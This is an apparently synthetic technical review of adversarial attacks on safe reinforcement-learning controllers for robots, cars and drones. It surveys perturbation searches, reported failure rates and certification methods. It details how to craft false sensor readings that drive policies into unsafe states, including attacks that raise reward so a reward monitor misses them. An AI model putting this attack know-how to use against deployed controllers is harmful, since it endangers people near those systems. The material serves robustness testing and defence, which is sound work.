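Researchers publish searches for adversarial perturbations as robustness tests. A tester who can move the system picks a state near a safe rollout and runs the policy from there. A tester who can falsify readings picks a new reading at every step, usually using an estimate of where each action will lead. In both cases, the result depends on what the search optimizes. Several well-known searches only try to lower reward, and the policies they attack may stay safe throughout.

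### Searching for a dangerous state

The simplest test shifts the state at random many times and counts the failures. If a share p of the permitted shifts causes failure, n trials miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the example system with a budget of 0.03, one shift in six causes failure at step 0, so a few dozen trials will almost certainly find one. The share can be far smaller in systems with more dimensions. If a robot falls only when nine coordinates all lie in the worst sixth of their permitted ranges, the share is about one in ten million, and 40,000 random trials have a 0.4% chance of finding a failure.

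Random testing also wastes most of the information in each simulation. Here are five 30-step runs of the example system, with the safety score of each (its margin at the worst state):

| Shifted start | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.401 | 0.403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

The first four runs are all safe, so counting failures does not distinguish between them. Their scores fall as the start moves up, which suggests trying a higher start next.

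Xiong and colleagues use the scores in this way through Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the lowest value of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Their function F(s′) is the worst safety score of the rollout that starts at s′. It has no formula, and each evaluation takes a full simulation. Around each state of a safe rollout, the search goes as follows:

1. Draw 10 random states within ε and simulate from each.
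2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model gives every untested state a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near tested states and larger elsewhere.
3. Pick the state with the largest expected improvement, E[max(F_best − 0.01 − F(s′), 0)], where F_best is the lowest score so far.
4. Simulate from that state, add the result to the model and return to step 2, until 30 such simulations are complete.

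Expected improvement is large where the model predicts a low score or where its predictions are very uncertain, so the search samples both near known weak points and in unexplored regions. Any state with a negative score is an attack. The tester needs the safety rule, a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and a copy of the policy to run, but doesn't need access to the policy's weights or the equations of motion.

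The method assumes that neighbouring states have similar scores, but this is false at a sharp boundary. In the example, the score falls by only 0.05 between starts of 0.35 and 0.40, then by about 2.4 between 0.40 and 0.41. A model fitted to starts between 0.35 and 0.40 would predict little danger just above 0.40. Even the small drop before 0.40 is partly luck, since it occurs only because a higher start is itself nearer the limit at 1.

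Forty simulations per state are also few when there are many dimensions. The humanoid's policy receives 44 numbers, and a box in 44 dimensions has about 18 trillion corners. Xiong and colleagues therefore search twice. After the first search, they train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to separate safe runs from unsafe ones. Each split in a tree divides the runs by the value of one dimension, and a dimension ranks higher the better its splits separate the two groups. The second search changes only the top-ranked dimensions. The humanoid has nine of these, which leaves a box with 512 corners.

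This ranking depends on the failures that the first search happened to find, so it may leave out a dimension that matters only in some other kind of fall. A high rank also doesn't always indicate a weakness in the policy. For example, the humanoid's safety rule sets a minimum height, so starting lower puts it closer to that limit whatever the policy does next.

### Why the largest change of action can be harmless

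A common way to choose a false reading is to search within ε of the true reading for the one that changes the policy's action the most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this action-difference attack in 2020. For a randomised policy, the attack maximises the difference between the action probabilities with and without the false reading, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The size of a change does not indicate its direction. Suppose the example system is at 0.39, the budget is 0.03, and the policy pushes down harder than usual when the reading is exactly 0.37 and more weakly than usual when it is exactly 0.41.

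| Reading | Action | Change in action | Next x | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (correct) | −0.080 | none | 0.388 | safe |
| 0.37 | −0.100 | 0.020 | 0.368 | safe, with a larger margin |
| 0.41 | −0.065 | 0.015 | 0.403 | fails |

The action-difference attacker gives a false reading of 0.37, which makes the system safer. Liu and colleagues found that on one of their simulated tasks, driving a car in a circle, this attack raised the safety cost less than random false readings did.

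Their maximum-cost attacker replaces the size of the change with an estimate of its consequences. It uses a critic, a network that estimates Q_c(s, a), the expected safety cost from now on if the policy takes action a in state s. The attacker chooses the false reading s′ that maximises

E[Q_c(s, a)], with a drawn from π(· | s′)

The critic receives the true state s, because the action will take effect in that state. In the table above, an accurate critic gives a high cost only to the action −0.065, so this attacker reports 0.41.

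Liu and colleagues find the reading by following the gradient of the estimated cost. They compute how the cost changes with the action and how the action changes with the reading, multiply the two, and move the reading in the direction that raises the cost. Some training methods use the same calculation to improve a policy's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the reading changes. A gradient search can miss a narrow fault, so a failed search is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Around 0.39, the example policy pushes with 0.08 for almost every reading, so the gradient is zero and does not lead the search to the weak push at 0.41.

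The critic also estimates cost as if all later readings will be correct. Starting from 0.18, the faulty policy described earlier recovers after any single false reading and fails only after two in a row. An exact critic therefore gives every available action a cost of zero at the first step, and the maximum-cost attacker can't distinguish the misreading that sets up the failure from one that has no effect. Real critics are approximate and may still give the more dangerous action a higher cost, but the method isn't designed to plan two steps ahead.

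### Tempting policies

The maximum-reward attacker makes the same calculation with a critic for reward instead of cost. Raising reward can be dangerous, even though training also maximises it, because of what Liu and colleagues call *tempting* policies. These policies earn more reward than the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint, so they must violate it.

A tempting policy earns more reward than the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint, so it must violate the constraint. A policy under attack behaves like a new policy. If the original policy is the best one that satisfies the constraint and the attack raises its reward, the new policy is tempting and therefore unsafe.

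Suppose a car's reward is proportional to its speed, the speed limit is 1.5 metres per second, and the policy holds a speed of 1.45. An attacker who makes 1.55 look like 1.45 causes the car to drive at 1.55, which raises the reward by about 7% and breaks the limit at every step. Someone who monitors only the reward would see a small improvement.

The argument requires the policy to be the best one permitted, but trained policies only approximate that. If the car had been driving at 1.2, the same misreading would have raised its speed to 1.3, which would have earned more reward without a violation. The argument also requires a task in which unsafe behaviour earns more reward. A walking robot rewarded for staying upright gets no extra reward for falling, so an attacker who maximises its reward may make it steadier.

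The attack does not always raise reward in practice. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, it lowered the average reward from 707 to 122. One reason may be that the critic's estimates are based on later readings being correct, but the attacker falsifies every reading.

### Attacks without a critic

Jiang and colleagues use no critics, but they assume that the attacker knows the written safety specification and can alter every sensor. The attacker first finds a harmful action, then looks for a false reading that brings the policy's action as close as possible to the harmful one.

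If the attacker knows the system's dynamics, they choose as the target action the one that leads to the next state with the lowest safety score. Otherwise, they train a second policy on a reversed constraint, so that "always stay clear of the hazard" becomes "eventually enter the hazard", and use the action it chooses in each state as the target. If the attacker doesn't know the original policy's weights either, they train a substitute policy for the same task and use it to compute the false readings.

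The search can identify a harmful action and still fail to make the policy take it. If no permitted reading changes the policy's action, as with the capped policy at 0.38, the second part of the search finds nothing. When there are several motor commands, the attainable action closest to the target may lack the component that made the target harmful. Another weakness, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, is that choosing the worst action at each step may not produce the worst sequence.

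They report that knowing the dynamics helped the attacker more than knowing the policy when the budget was small, and less when it was large. They argue that an attacker with a small budget cannot steer the policy precisely, so a better target matters more than a better steering method. The evidence for small budgets is thin, though. At the smallest budget, the two kinds of attacker differed by at most 2.4 percentage points over 500 runs, which could be chance.

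*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* removes the need for a specification too. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching environment that supplies the task's reward, and uses them to build three models:

- A constraint score ĉ. A network learns to output −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states that the attacker's own learning policy visits while pursuing reward. A high score marks a state that attracts the learner but that the safe policy avoids.
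- A substitute policy π̂. This is the learner itself, which also trains to avoid high-scoring states.
- A dynamics model f̂, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step the attacker looks for the change δ, within ε, that maximises

ĉ(f̂(o, π̂(o + δ)))

where o is the true observation. The attacker then adds δ to the real policy's input. No one has tried it on that policy beforehand, so the attack works only as far as the substitute reacts in a similar way.

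The constraint score is trained to predict which policy visited a state, not whether the state is dangerous, and an unskilled learner may visit states that the safe policy avoids for reasons other than danger. To check whether the score reflects danger, the researchers shuffled the −1 and +1 labels before training it. The attack then caused less safety cost on all four tasks, so the unshuffled score captures something about danger. The check used the target policy's own gradients, so it tests the score and not the substitute.

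An attacker can use recordings of a policy other than the one under attack. On one car task, recordings of another safe policy produced a working attack, although recordings of the target did not. Keeping a policy's own logs secret may therefore offer little protection.

### The least noise that leads to failure

These searches fix ε and look for harmful perturbations. Another approach is to look for the smallest errors in the readings that would drive the system into the unsafe set. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a tree search can find these errors exactly for a given starting state and horizon.

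Each node of the tree is a state and each branch is an action. The noise of a branch is the smallest change in the reading that makes the policy choose that action, so it is zero for the action the policy would choose anyway. The tester approximates this change by repeatedly narrowing the range of inputs given to a network verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a range produces a certain output or supplies one that does. The noise of a path is the largest noise of any branch on it.

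The search always extends the path with the least noise so far and stops when a path reaches the unsafe set. No path with less noise can reach that set, because the search would have extended it first.

Suppose the example policy can only push down with 0.08, push up with 0.08 or stay idle, and that it idles on readings between −0.04 and 0.04. The system starts at x = 0.38. The reading must be off by 0.34 to make the policy idle at step 0, and x then rises to 0.456. At step 6, when x is 0.340, an error of 0.300 is enough to make it idle, and x rises to 0.408. If the policy idles at step 7 instead, x rises only to 0.394 and the policy recovers.

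The best single false reading comes at step 6. A sequence of three false readings, starting at step 11, needs errors of at most 0.298, and few people would find it by hand. The drawback of an exact search is the size of the tree. Over 15 steps, there are about 14 million possible action sequences with 3 actions and about a billion billion with 16.

### Why a few steps matter most

A physical shift works best when the system is close to the boundary between recovery and failure. The growth that would amplify a successful shift also moves the undisturbed system away from the boundary, so the opportunity to attack is brief. In the safe rollout that starts at 0.38, the shift needed to cross the boundary at 0.4 rises from 0.02 at step 0 to 0.124 at step 10.

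The best time to introduce a false reading also depends on how easily the policy's action can be changed. The three-action policy is easier to mislead at step 6 than at step 0, even though x is three times further from the boundary by then.

Xiong and colleagues search around every state of the rollout, so they need no rule for choosing when to perturb. This takes 40,000 simulations for a rollout of 1,000 steps. By contrast, an attacker who falsifies readings during a run has to decide at each step whether to act.

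Lin and colleagues proposed an early rule in 2017 for choosing when to perturb the policy's input. Their attacker compares the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions and changes the image only when the gap is large. A strong preference suggests that the choice of action matters, as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. The attack was designed to lower the game score, and a strong preference does not necessarily mean that an unsafe state is near.

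Liu and colleagues' high-risk-only variant of the action-difference attack still maximizes the change in action, but it attacks only when a critic's estimate of future safety cost exceeds a threshold. They reason that a false reading in a state far from any violation is unlikely to cause one. In their experiments, the variant caused violations more effectively than the plain action-difference attack, but in most tasks less effectively than the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

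An estimate of future cost can still miss the most sensitive moment. In the example, the policy recovers from every state below 0.4, so the exact future cost is zero at 0.399, the same as at 0.1. The rule would therefore not trigger at 0.399, although a physical shift of 0.004 from there is enough to cause a failure. If the system has some randomness, as with the coin-tossing policy, the expected cost rises gradually towards the boundary and gives some warning.

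*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces STAR, a method that chooses which state coordinates to falsify rather than which steps. STAR divides the coordinates into critical and redundant ones and gives the critical ones most of the perturbation budget. With ε at 0.05 and a weight of 0.9 on the critical coordinates, each of these can change by 0.045 and each redundant one by 0.005. In a preliminary test with a four-wheeled robot, false readings spread evenly over all coordinates caused only small detours. Concentrating the same budget on the robot's frontal direction sent it into hazards and kept it from the goal.

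STAR trains its attacker by reinforcement learning over whole rollouts, so the attacker can learn perturbations that help the attack only at later steps. STAR is designed to steer the policy into vulnerable states, but it measures success by lost reward and has no separate term for safety.

The paper justifies the design with two mathematical conditions for a successful attack. As printed, both depend on the attacked probability minus the original one, summed over all actions. That sum is always zero because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so only the experiments can support STAR.

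The searches differ widely in the access they require. Every search that uses false readings also needs a way to alter the policy's input while the policy is running.

| Search | Aim | Access to the policy | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation (Xiong and colleagues) | Break the safety rule | A copy to run | The safety rule; a simulator that can start in any state |
| Action difference | Change the action | Gradients | None |
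| High-risk-only variant (Liu and colleagues) | Change the action at risky moments | Gradients and a cost critic | None |
| Maximum cost (Liu and colleagues) | Raise the safety cost | Gradients and a cost critic | None |
| Maximum reward (Liu and colleagues) | Raise reward, and so cause violations | Gradients and a reward critic | A task with tempting policies |
| Reversed constraints (Jiang and colleagues) | Break the safety specification | None if the attacker trains a substitute; otherwise gradients | The specification; an environment for training |
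| Recorded behaviour (*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*) | Raise the safety cost | None | 20 recorded safe episodes; a matching environment with rewards |
| Least-noise search | Reach the unsafe set with the smallest errors | The full network, with a short list of actions | The unsafe set; a simulator |
| Timed attack (Lin and colleagues) | Lower reward | Action probabilities and gradients | None |
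| STAR (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Lower reward | The full network | An environment for training the attacker |

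## How often do trained policies fail under such perturbations?

Published failure rates range from below 0.01% to 100%. Researchers test different policies and attacks, and they also measure failure differently. Some count the simulations that became unsafe, some count unsafe steps per episode, and others count the episodes that ended in an accident.

### Failures per simulation

In 2020, Xiong and colleagues tested physical state perturbations on 20 policies for nine simulated systems. Their random search ran the policy from 40,000 randomly shifted states within ε of a safe rollout. Their directed search used Bayesian optimisation, with 40 simulations around every state of the rollout. The percentages below are the shares of these simulations that became unsafe.

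| System | Policies | Random search | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 0.41–1.71% | 1.97–5.27% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.36–4.40% | 4.68–14.54% |
| Ant | 5 | 0.17–5.79% | 1.26–14.83% |
| Humanoid | 1 | 0.38% | 2.00% |
| Pendulum | 1 | 0.03% | 8.72% |
| Platoon of 4 cars keeping a safe distance | 1 | 0.01% | 3.82% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 1 | 0.72% | 4.13% |
| Helicopter | 1 | 0.00% | 0.26% |
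| F-16 | 1 | 0.01% | 2.60% |

Directed search produced a higher failure rate than random search for all 20 policies, but the size of the increase varied widely. The rate rose from 0.90% to 14.54% for one HalfCheetah policy and only from 1.71% to 1.97% for one Hopper policy. The lowest random-search rates are imprecise because they reflect so few failures. The F-16's 0.01% is about four failures in 40,000 runs, and the helicopter's 0.00% is at most two.

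These figures don't measure an attacker's chance of success. A directed attack on one rollout of 1,000 steps takes 40,000 simulations, 40 at each step, so a rate of 14.54% means about 5,800 unsafe runs, and an attacker who can rehearse in a simulator needs only one. The rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across steps. The same rate could come from a policy that fails every simulation at about 145 steps and is safe at the rest, or from one that fails about six of the 40 simulations at every step and so is never safe.

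In the example system with ε = 0.03, random shifts can cause failure only at the first three steps of the safe rollout. The average failure rate is 1.4% over the first 20 states and drops to 0.29% over 100 states, because the extra states all lie close to zero. The policy is no safer in the longer test, and an attacker who picks the step and the shift succeeds every time in both tests.

The directed search starts a quarter of its simulations from random points, so the directed failure rate depends on the search as well as the policy. If those runs failed at the random rate of 0.90% for that HalfCheetah policy, the other three quarters failed about 19% of the time.

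The two searches can also rank policies very differently. The three Hopper policies were each trained with a different algorithm: A2C, PPO or TRPO. The PPO policy had the lowest failure rate under random shifts, 0.41%, but the highest under the directed search, 5.27%. An engineer who chose among them by random testing would therefore have picked the policy that failed most often under the directed search. With only one trained policy per algorithm, these results are weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

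### Do the same states defeat other policies?

Xiong and colleagues also started other policies for the same robot from the adversarial states they had found. The A2C Hopper policy failed from 98% of the states that made the PPO policy fail, but the PPO policy failed from only 13% of the states that made the A2C policy fail.

The example system shows how this lopsided result can arise. A policy that uses the actuator's full strength fails only from states above 0.5, and the capped policy fails from all of those too. But the capped policy also fails from some states between 0.40 and 0.41, where the stronger policy does not. If the PPO Hopper policy likewise fails from a smaller region, it can avoid failure from states taken from A2C and still have the most failures near its own rollouts, provided those rollouts pass close to that region.

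Among the Ant policies, more than 78% of the states that caused the policy trained with the DDPG algorithm to fail also caused each of the others to fail. Adversarial states transferred less often between the HalfCheetah policies. One policy's gait may pass through postures from which another policy would fall even without a shift, so a high transfer rate need not mean that a small shift is dangerous to both. The transfer test has no control for this, such as starting the second policy from the unshifted states of the first policy's rollout.

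False readings that make one policy fail do not always make another fail. In one simulated task, a wingman has to rejoin a lead aircraft without coming within 150 feet of it. The least-noise search found false readings that caused a collision when the policy chose from a short list of rudder and throttle settings. The same readings brought the aircraft closer together when the policy could choose any setting, but never caused a collision.

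The data used to build an attack may transfer between policies more reliably than the perturbations themselves. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* compares attacks built from recordings of the target policy with attacks built from recordings of another policy. Across 11 pairs of policies and three budgets, the median ratio of the safety costs was 1.03. Attacks built from the target's recordings were stronger than random noise in 19 of the 33 cases, compared with 25 for attacks built from the other policy's recordings.

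### Costs under false readings

The experiments of Liu and colleagues from 2022 falsify the readings at every step and measure average safety cost per episode. For each of six tasks they trained policies with five random seeds and ran each policy for 50 episodes. The Run tasks reward speed along a corridor and the Circle tasks reward driving or flying in a circle wider than the safe region. Each cell gives reward first and safety cost second, for policies trained without any defence:

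| Task | ε | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346, 0.0 | 340, 79 | 359, 79 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703, 1.3 | 693, 66 | 714, 121 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447, 1.3 | 248, 39 | 296, 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707, 4.6 | 153, 24 | 122, 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187, 4.5 | 186, 67 | 232, 81 |

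Maximising reward did at least as much harm as maximising cost in five of the six tasks. It also raised the reward in four of the six, so an operator who watched only the reward would have noticed the attack only on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle. On Drone-Circle, the variant that changes the action only at risky moments did more harm than either attack, raising the cost to 29.

The standard deviation of the Car-Run cost under attack was below 1, so the car broke its limits for nearly the same number of steps in every episode. This is consistent with a car that exceeds the speed limit soon after the start and stays above it. The cost of 184 therefore probably reflects one lasting violation per episode rather than 184 separate accidents.

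Jiang and colleagues, who presented their attacks at a conference in 2024, count the share of runs that break the safety rule at least once. They ran 500 experiments for each setting, starting from random points, and stopped each one when the system reached its goal or broke the rule. An attacker with full access knows both the policy and the dynamics:

| Task | Longest run, in steps | No attack | Full access, ε = 0.01 | Full access, ε = 0.15 | No access, ε = 0.15 |
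|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (reach a goal, avoid hazards) | 10,000 | under 2% | 5.6% | 74.6% | 38.6% |
| CarCircle (circle without hitting a wall) | 5,000 | under 2% | 23.2% | 90.4% | 19.2% |
| DC motor (turn to a set angle) | 50 | under 1% | 18.8% | 46.0% | 22.4% |
| Bicycle (reach a set speed and steering angle) | 50 | under 1% | 18.4% | 46.2% | 28.8% |

Jiang and colleagues contrast the 90.4% on CarCircle with the results of three older attacks that were not designed to cause safety violations, the best of which reached 16.8%. Those attacks had no access to the policy or the dynamics, so the fair comparison is with the 19.2% in the last column. With 500 runs each, that gap of 2.4 percentage points could easily be chance. On PointGoal the advantage is clear, at 38.6% against 11.4%.

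### What random noise does at the same budget

The results of Jiang and colleagues have no control with random false readings, so it is hard to tell how far their violations depend on an intelligent attacker. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, from 2026, includes one. It attacked one policy on each of five simulated tasks, four of them with policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The costs below are unsafe steps per episode of at most 300 steps, at ε = 0.10:

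| Task | No attack | Random noise | Attack through a substitute policy | Attack with the real policy's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

The substitute-policy figures are averages over 50 episodes, and the others are averages over 20. On DroneRun, random noise of the same size as the attack made about 43% of the steps unsafe, twice as many as the attack through the substitute did. Comparing the attack's 65.6 unsafe steps only with the zero for no attack would therefore overstate how much damage was due to the attacker.

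On the drone task, the same attack objective produced four times the cost when it used the real policy's gradients, so that comparison reflects a weak substitute rather than a policy that resists deliberate attack. Across all five tasks, with three budgets each, the attack through the substitute did more harm than every kind of random noise in 12 of 15 conditions. The exceptions were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller ones.

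At the largest budgets, the attack through the substitute raised the cost to 125 on CarCircle and to about 256 on both CarRun and DroneRun. The fifth task, a driving simulation called MetaDrive, used much smaller budgets, from 0.003 to 0.007. Its cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 in episodes of up to 1,001 steps, while the average reward stayed between 247 and 256, compared with 256.5 without an attack. The paper also points out that the reward on DroneRun rose with the budget, from 829 to 964, as the cost climbed. Both figures are below the 1,137 earned without an attack, so a monitor that compared the reward with its normal level could still have detected a loss.

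A fair random-noise control also has to match the attack in size. Noise drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] in each coordinate typically has an L2 norm about 58% as large as that of an attack that shifts every coordinate by the full ε. Noise that shifts each coordinate by +ε or −ε at random has the same norm as that attack. The 2026 experiments used both kinds of noise in the four tasks of the table.

### When a crash lowers the cost

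The total cost of an episode is the number of unsafe steps in it. An attack that ends the episode early by crashing the drone can therefore produce a lower total cost than one that keeps the drone flying just outside the permitted zone.

On DroneCircle, as the perturbation budget ε grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264. The total cost rose from 27 at ε = 0.01 to 55 at 0.05, then fell to 43 at 0.10. The main graph for this task in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* stops at 0.05, before the total cost falls, but the paper's text reports and explains the decline.

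Early crashes may also partly explain Liu and colleagues' strange Drone-Circle result, in which the attacks cut the reward by about 80% but raised the cost less than on any other task.

A task's rules can make its cost a worse measure of safety. In the MetaDrive experiments, only driving faster than 10 km/h counted towards the cost. Leaving the road or colliding ended the episode without adding any cost, so an attack that caused an immediate collision would have scored as perfectly safe. In the example system, the run that starts at 0.42 has a cost of 82 over 100 steps, but its cost would be only 1 if the simulation stopped when x passed 1.

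### How small an error is enough?

The least-noise search measures the size of the error needed to cause a failure, rather than the failure rate at a chosen ε. For neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, errors of 0.63% of each variable's range were enough to bring one aircraft within 500 feet of another. When the search could alter only one angle, it needed an error of about 5 degrees. In the wingman task, it needed errors of 7.1% of the range. For position, that is just under 100 feet, less than the length of the aircraft.

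Most of the ACAS Xu failures needed false readings at more than three quarters of the steps, and no failure in any of the four systems came from a single false reading. A single false reading could still be harmful, because the search looks for the smallest error, and one larger error might have the same effect as many small ones.

Because its result is exact up to a small numerical tolerance, this search can also serve as a benchmark for other attacks. From one Cart Pole start, over 15 steps and 50 trials at each budget, the errors needed were:

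| Attack | Error at the first success | Error at which every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Least-noise search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Planned attack on a few critical steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Lin and colleagues' timed attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

At a budget of 10%, a tester starting the same policy from the same state would report a failure rate of 100% with the trained attacker and 0% with either of the last two attacks. A low failure rate under one attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The last two attacks also minimize the number of perturbed steps, which is a harder task. On Cart Pole, however, they generally needed about eight steps, while the least-noise search found failures with as few as six.

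### Tests on physical robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked the walking policies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They began in simulation with a simple policy that walks without sensing the terrain. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no fall in 1,000 trials, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot by joystick. Three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. A trained attacker with comparable limits took 1.4 seconds.

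Their main target was a much more robust policy, which had walked through underground courses in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The attacker had three channels:

| Channel | Limit | Kind of interference | Tested on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation reading | 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw | Observation perturbation | Yes |
| Walking command | 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second | Hostile instruction | Yes |
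| Force on the feet | 15 newtons | Physical disturbance | No, simulation only |

In simulation, the attack needed at least two channels to make the robot fall, and any two were enough. Shi and colleagues then used false orientation readings and hostile commands to destabilise the real robot on flat ground. They stopped the trial before the robot hit the floor, to protect the hardware. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

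The 3-degree limit is realistic. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's own estimate of its orientation was at times wrong by almost that much, and errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. However, false readings alone did not topple the robot. The real-robot test shows that the failure is possible outside a simulator, but not how often it happens, because the paper doesn't report the number of trials.

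In simulation, when the attacker's only objective was to minimise the walking policy's reward, its attacks made the robot track commands badly but could not make it fall.

The 2026 experiments of *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* do provide counts on hardware. A small robot car drove segments of 300 steps on an indoor track. One network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy received these together with the measured speed and turning rate. The attack changed each of the 130 numbers by at most 0.1:

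| Condition | Segments in which the car left the track | Average cost, as a share of the segment |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Two action-difference attacks through the substitute | 10 of 25 | 34.7% and 30.8% |
| Demonstration-guided attack through the substitute | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Demonstration-guided attack with the real policy's gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

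Five segments are too few to estimate the exit rate under random noise precisely. Even if noise drove the car off the track 45% of the time, five segments in a row would pass without an exit one time in 20. But if noise and attack were equally dangerous, the difference between 17 exits in 19 segments under attack and none in 5 under noise would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 comparisons. At twice the budget, random noise matched to the attack in both L2 norm and range still caused no exits in nine segments, while an attack using the policy's gradients caused exits in all nine.

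The order of the runs is a weakness because the researchers didn't alternate between attacked and unattacked segments. A change in the battery, floor or light during a session could have affected one condition more than another. The researchers drove four sessions over two days and ended each with an unattacked run, so comparisons within a session are more reliable. In all four of these comparisons, the demonstration-guided attack reduced performance more than the action-difference attack.

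The cost column is calculated differently from the simulated costs. Every step remaining in the segment after the car leaves the track counts as unsafe, so an early exit raises the cost instead of lowering it. Half of the attacked segments lasted no more than about 93 steps, and an exit at step 93 alone adds 69% of the segment to the cost. Most of the 65.2% under attack therefore comes from steps the car never drove. The 9% without an attack comes from speeding and sharp turns, with a turn counted as sharp above the level that the car's normal driving exceeded 5% of the time.

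The attack changed the numbers inside the computer after the camera had captured its images, so the test models an intruder in the perception software. The researchers did not try to manipulate what the camera captured.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked

Even a single policy has many failure rates. For the capped policy in the example, starting at 0.38 with ε = 0.03, the measures used in these studies give:

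| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shifts that cause failure, over 100 states of the rollout | 0.29% |
| Rollouts that fail when the attacker picks the step and the shift | 100% |
| The same, if the test ends after 20 steps | 0% |
| Unsafe steps per 100-step run, after a shift to 0.41 at step 0 | 78 |
| The same, if the run ends at the first unsafe step | 1 |
| Smallest shift that causes failure | just over 0.02 |
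| Rollouts that fail when the attacker falsifies every reading | 0% |

A difference in maximum run length alone can reverse which system looks more vulnerable. With full access and ε = 0.15, the attack of Jiang and colleagues succeeded in 90.4% of the CarCircle runs, which could last 5,000 steps, and 46.0% of the DC motor runs, which could last only 50. If every run lasted its maximum length and the danger were equal at each step, the chance of failure per step would be about 0.05% for the car and 1.2% for the motor. These figures are only illustrative because many runs ended sooner.

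In the 2026 simulations, ε applies to raw readings, so a budget of 0.10 can't be compared with the least-noise results, which are percentages of each variable's range, or with the 0.001 by which Xiong and colleagues shifted the Hopper's true state.

Failure can also mean different things in tasks with the same name. In Jiang and colleagues' version of CarCircle, the car fails when it hits a wall. In the 2026 paper's version, it collects a cost of 1 for every step it spends beyond a line, which it can cross without hitting anything. A violation rate of 90.4% and a cost of 125 therefore measure different events.

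Total costs can occasionally be converted into the share of time a policy spent in unsafe states. For policies from the same release, Liu and colleagues report a cost of 184 on Car-Run and the 2026 paper reports 257. Without an attack, the car earned a reward of 561 in the older test and 853 over 300 steps in the newer one. If it earned reward at the same rate in both, the older episodes lasted about 197 steps. The attacked car was then unsafe for about 93% of the time in the older test and 86% in the newer one, so the newer attack was slightly less damaging despite its larger total cost. The newer attack also had a larger budget, 0.20 against 0.05, but worked without access to the policy, and the two totals are not enough to determine which of these differences mattered more.

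## Can a policy be proved safe, or made safer, against such perturbations?

An attack can prove that a policy is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because another attack may succeed where the first failed. Liu and colleagues trained drone policies on randomly perturbed readings and then attacked them. The average safety cost per episode was 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack and 33 under the maximum-reward attack with the same budget, so a tester who ran only the maximum-cost attack would have judged the training a success.

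A proof of safety has to cover every perturbation within the budget, including those that no search has tried. The proof is short for single physical shifts in the example system. Under the capped policy, x never leaves the range from −0.4 to 0.4 once it is inside, and the rollout from 0.38 never rises above 0.38. A single shift of up to 0.02 therefore can't cause a failure at any step. Such a short proof is rarely possible for neural networks that control robots, so verification methods compute conservative bounds instead.

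### Following every action an attacker can cause

Wu and colleagues certify policies against false observations. They look for the largest ε at which no sequence of perturbations, each within ε, brings the true state into the unsafe set before the horizon. The exact value is usually out of reach, so their algorithm returns a lower bound. It tries a list of increasing values of ε. For each one it does the following:

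1. Bound the predicted state. The attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. A network verifier computes how far the estimated positions of other vehicles can move as a result, and puts a box around all the possible estimates.
2. Bound the actions. The policy gives each action a value and takes the action with the highest. The verifier computes the lowest and highest value that each action can have inside the box. An action stays on the list unless its highest value is below another action's lowest.
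3. Follow every branch. The simulator moves the true state on under each listed action, and the algorithm repeats steps 1 and 2 at every new state until the horizon.
4. Accept or stop. If no branch reaches the unsafe set, the algorithm accepts this ε and tries the next. If a branch does, it returns the last ε that it accepted. A policy that becomes unsafe without any attack gets zero.

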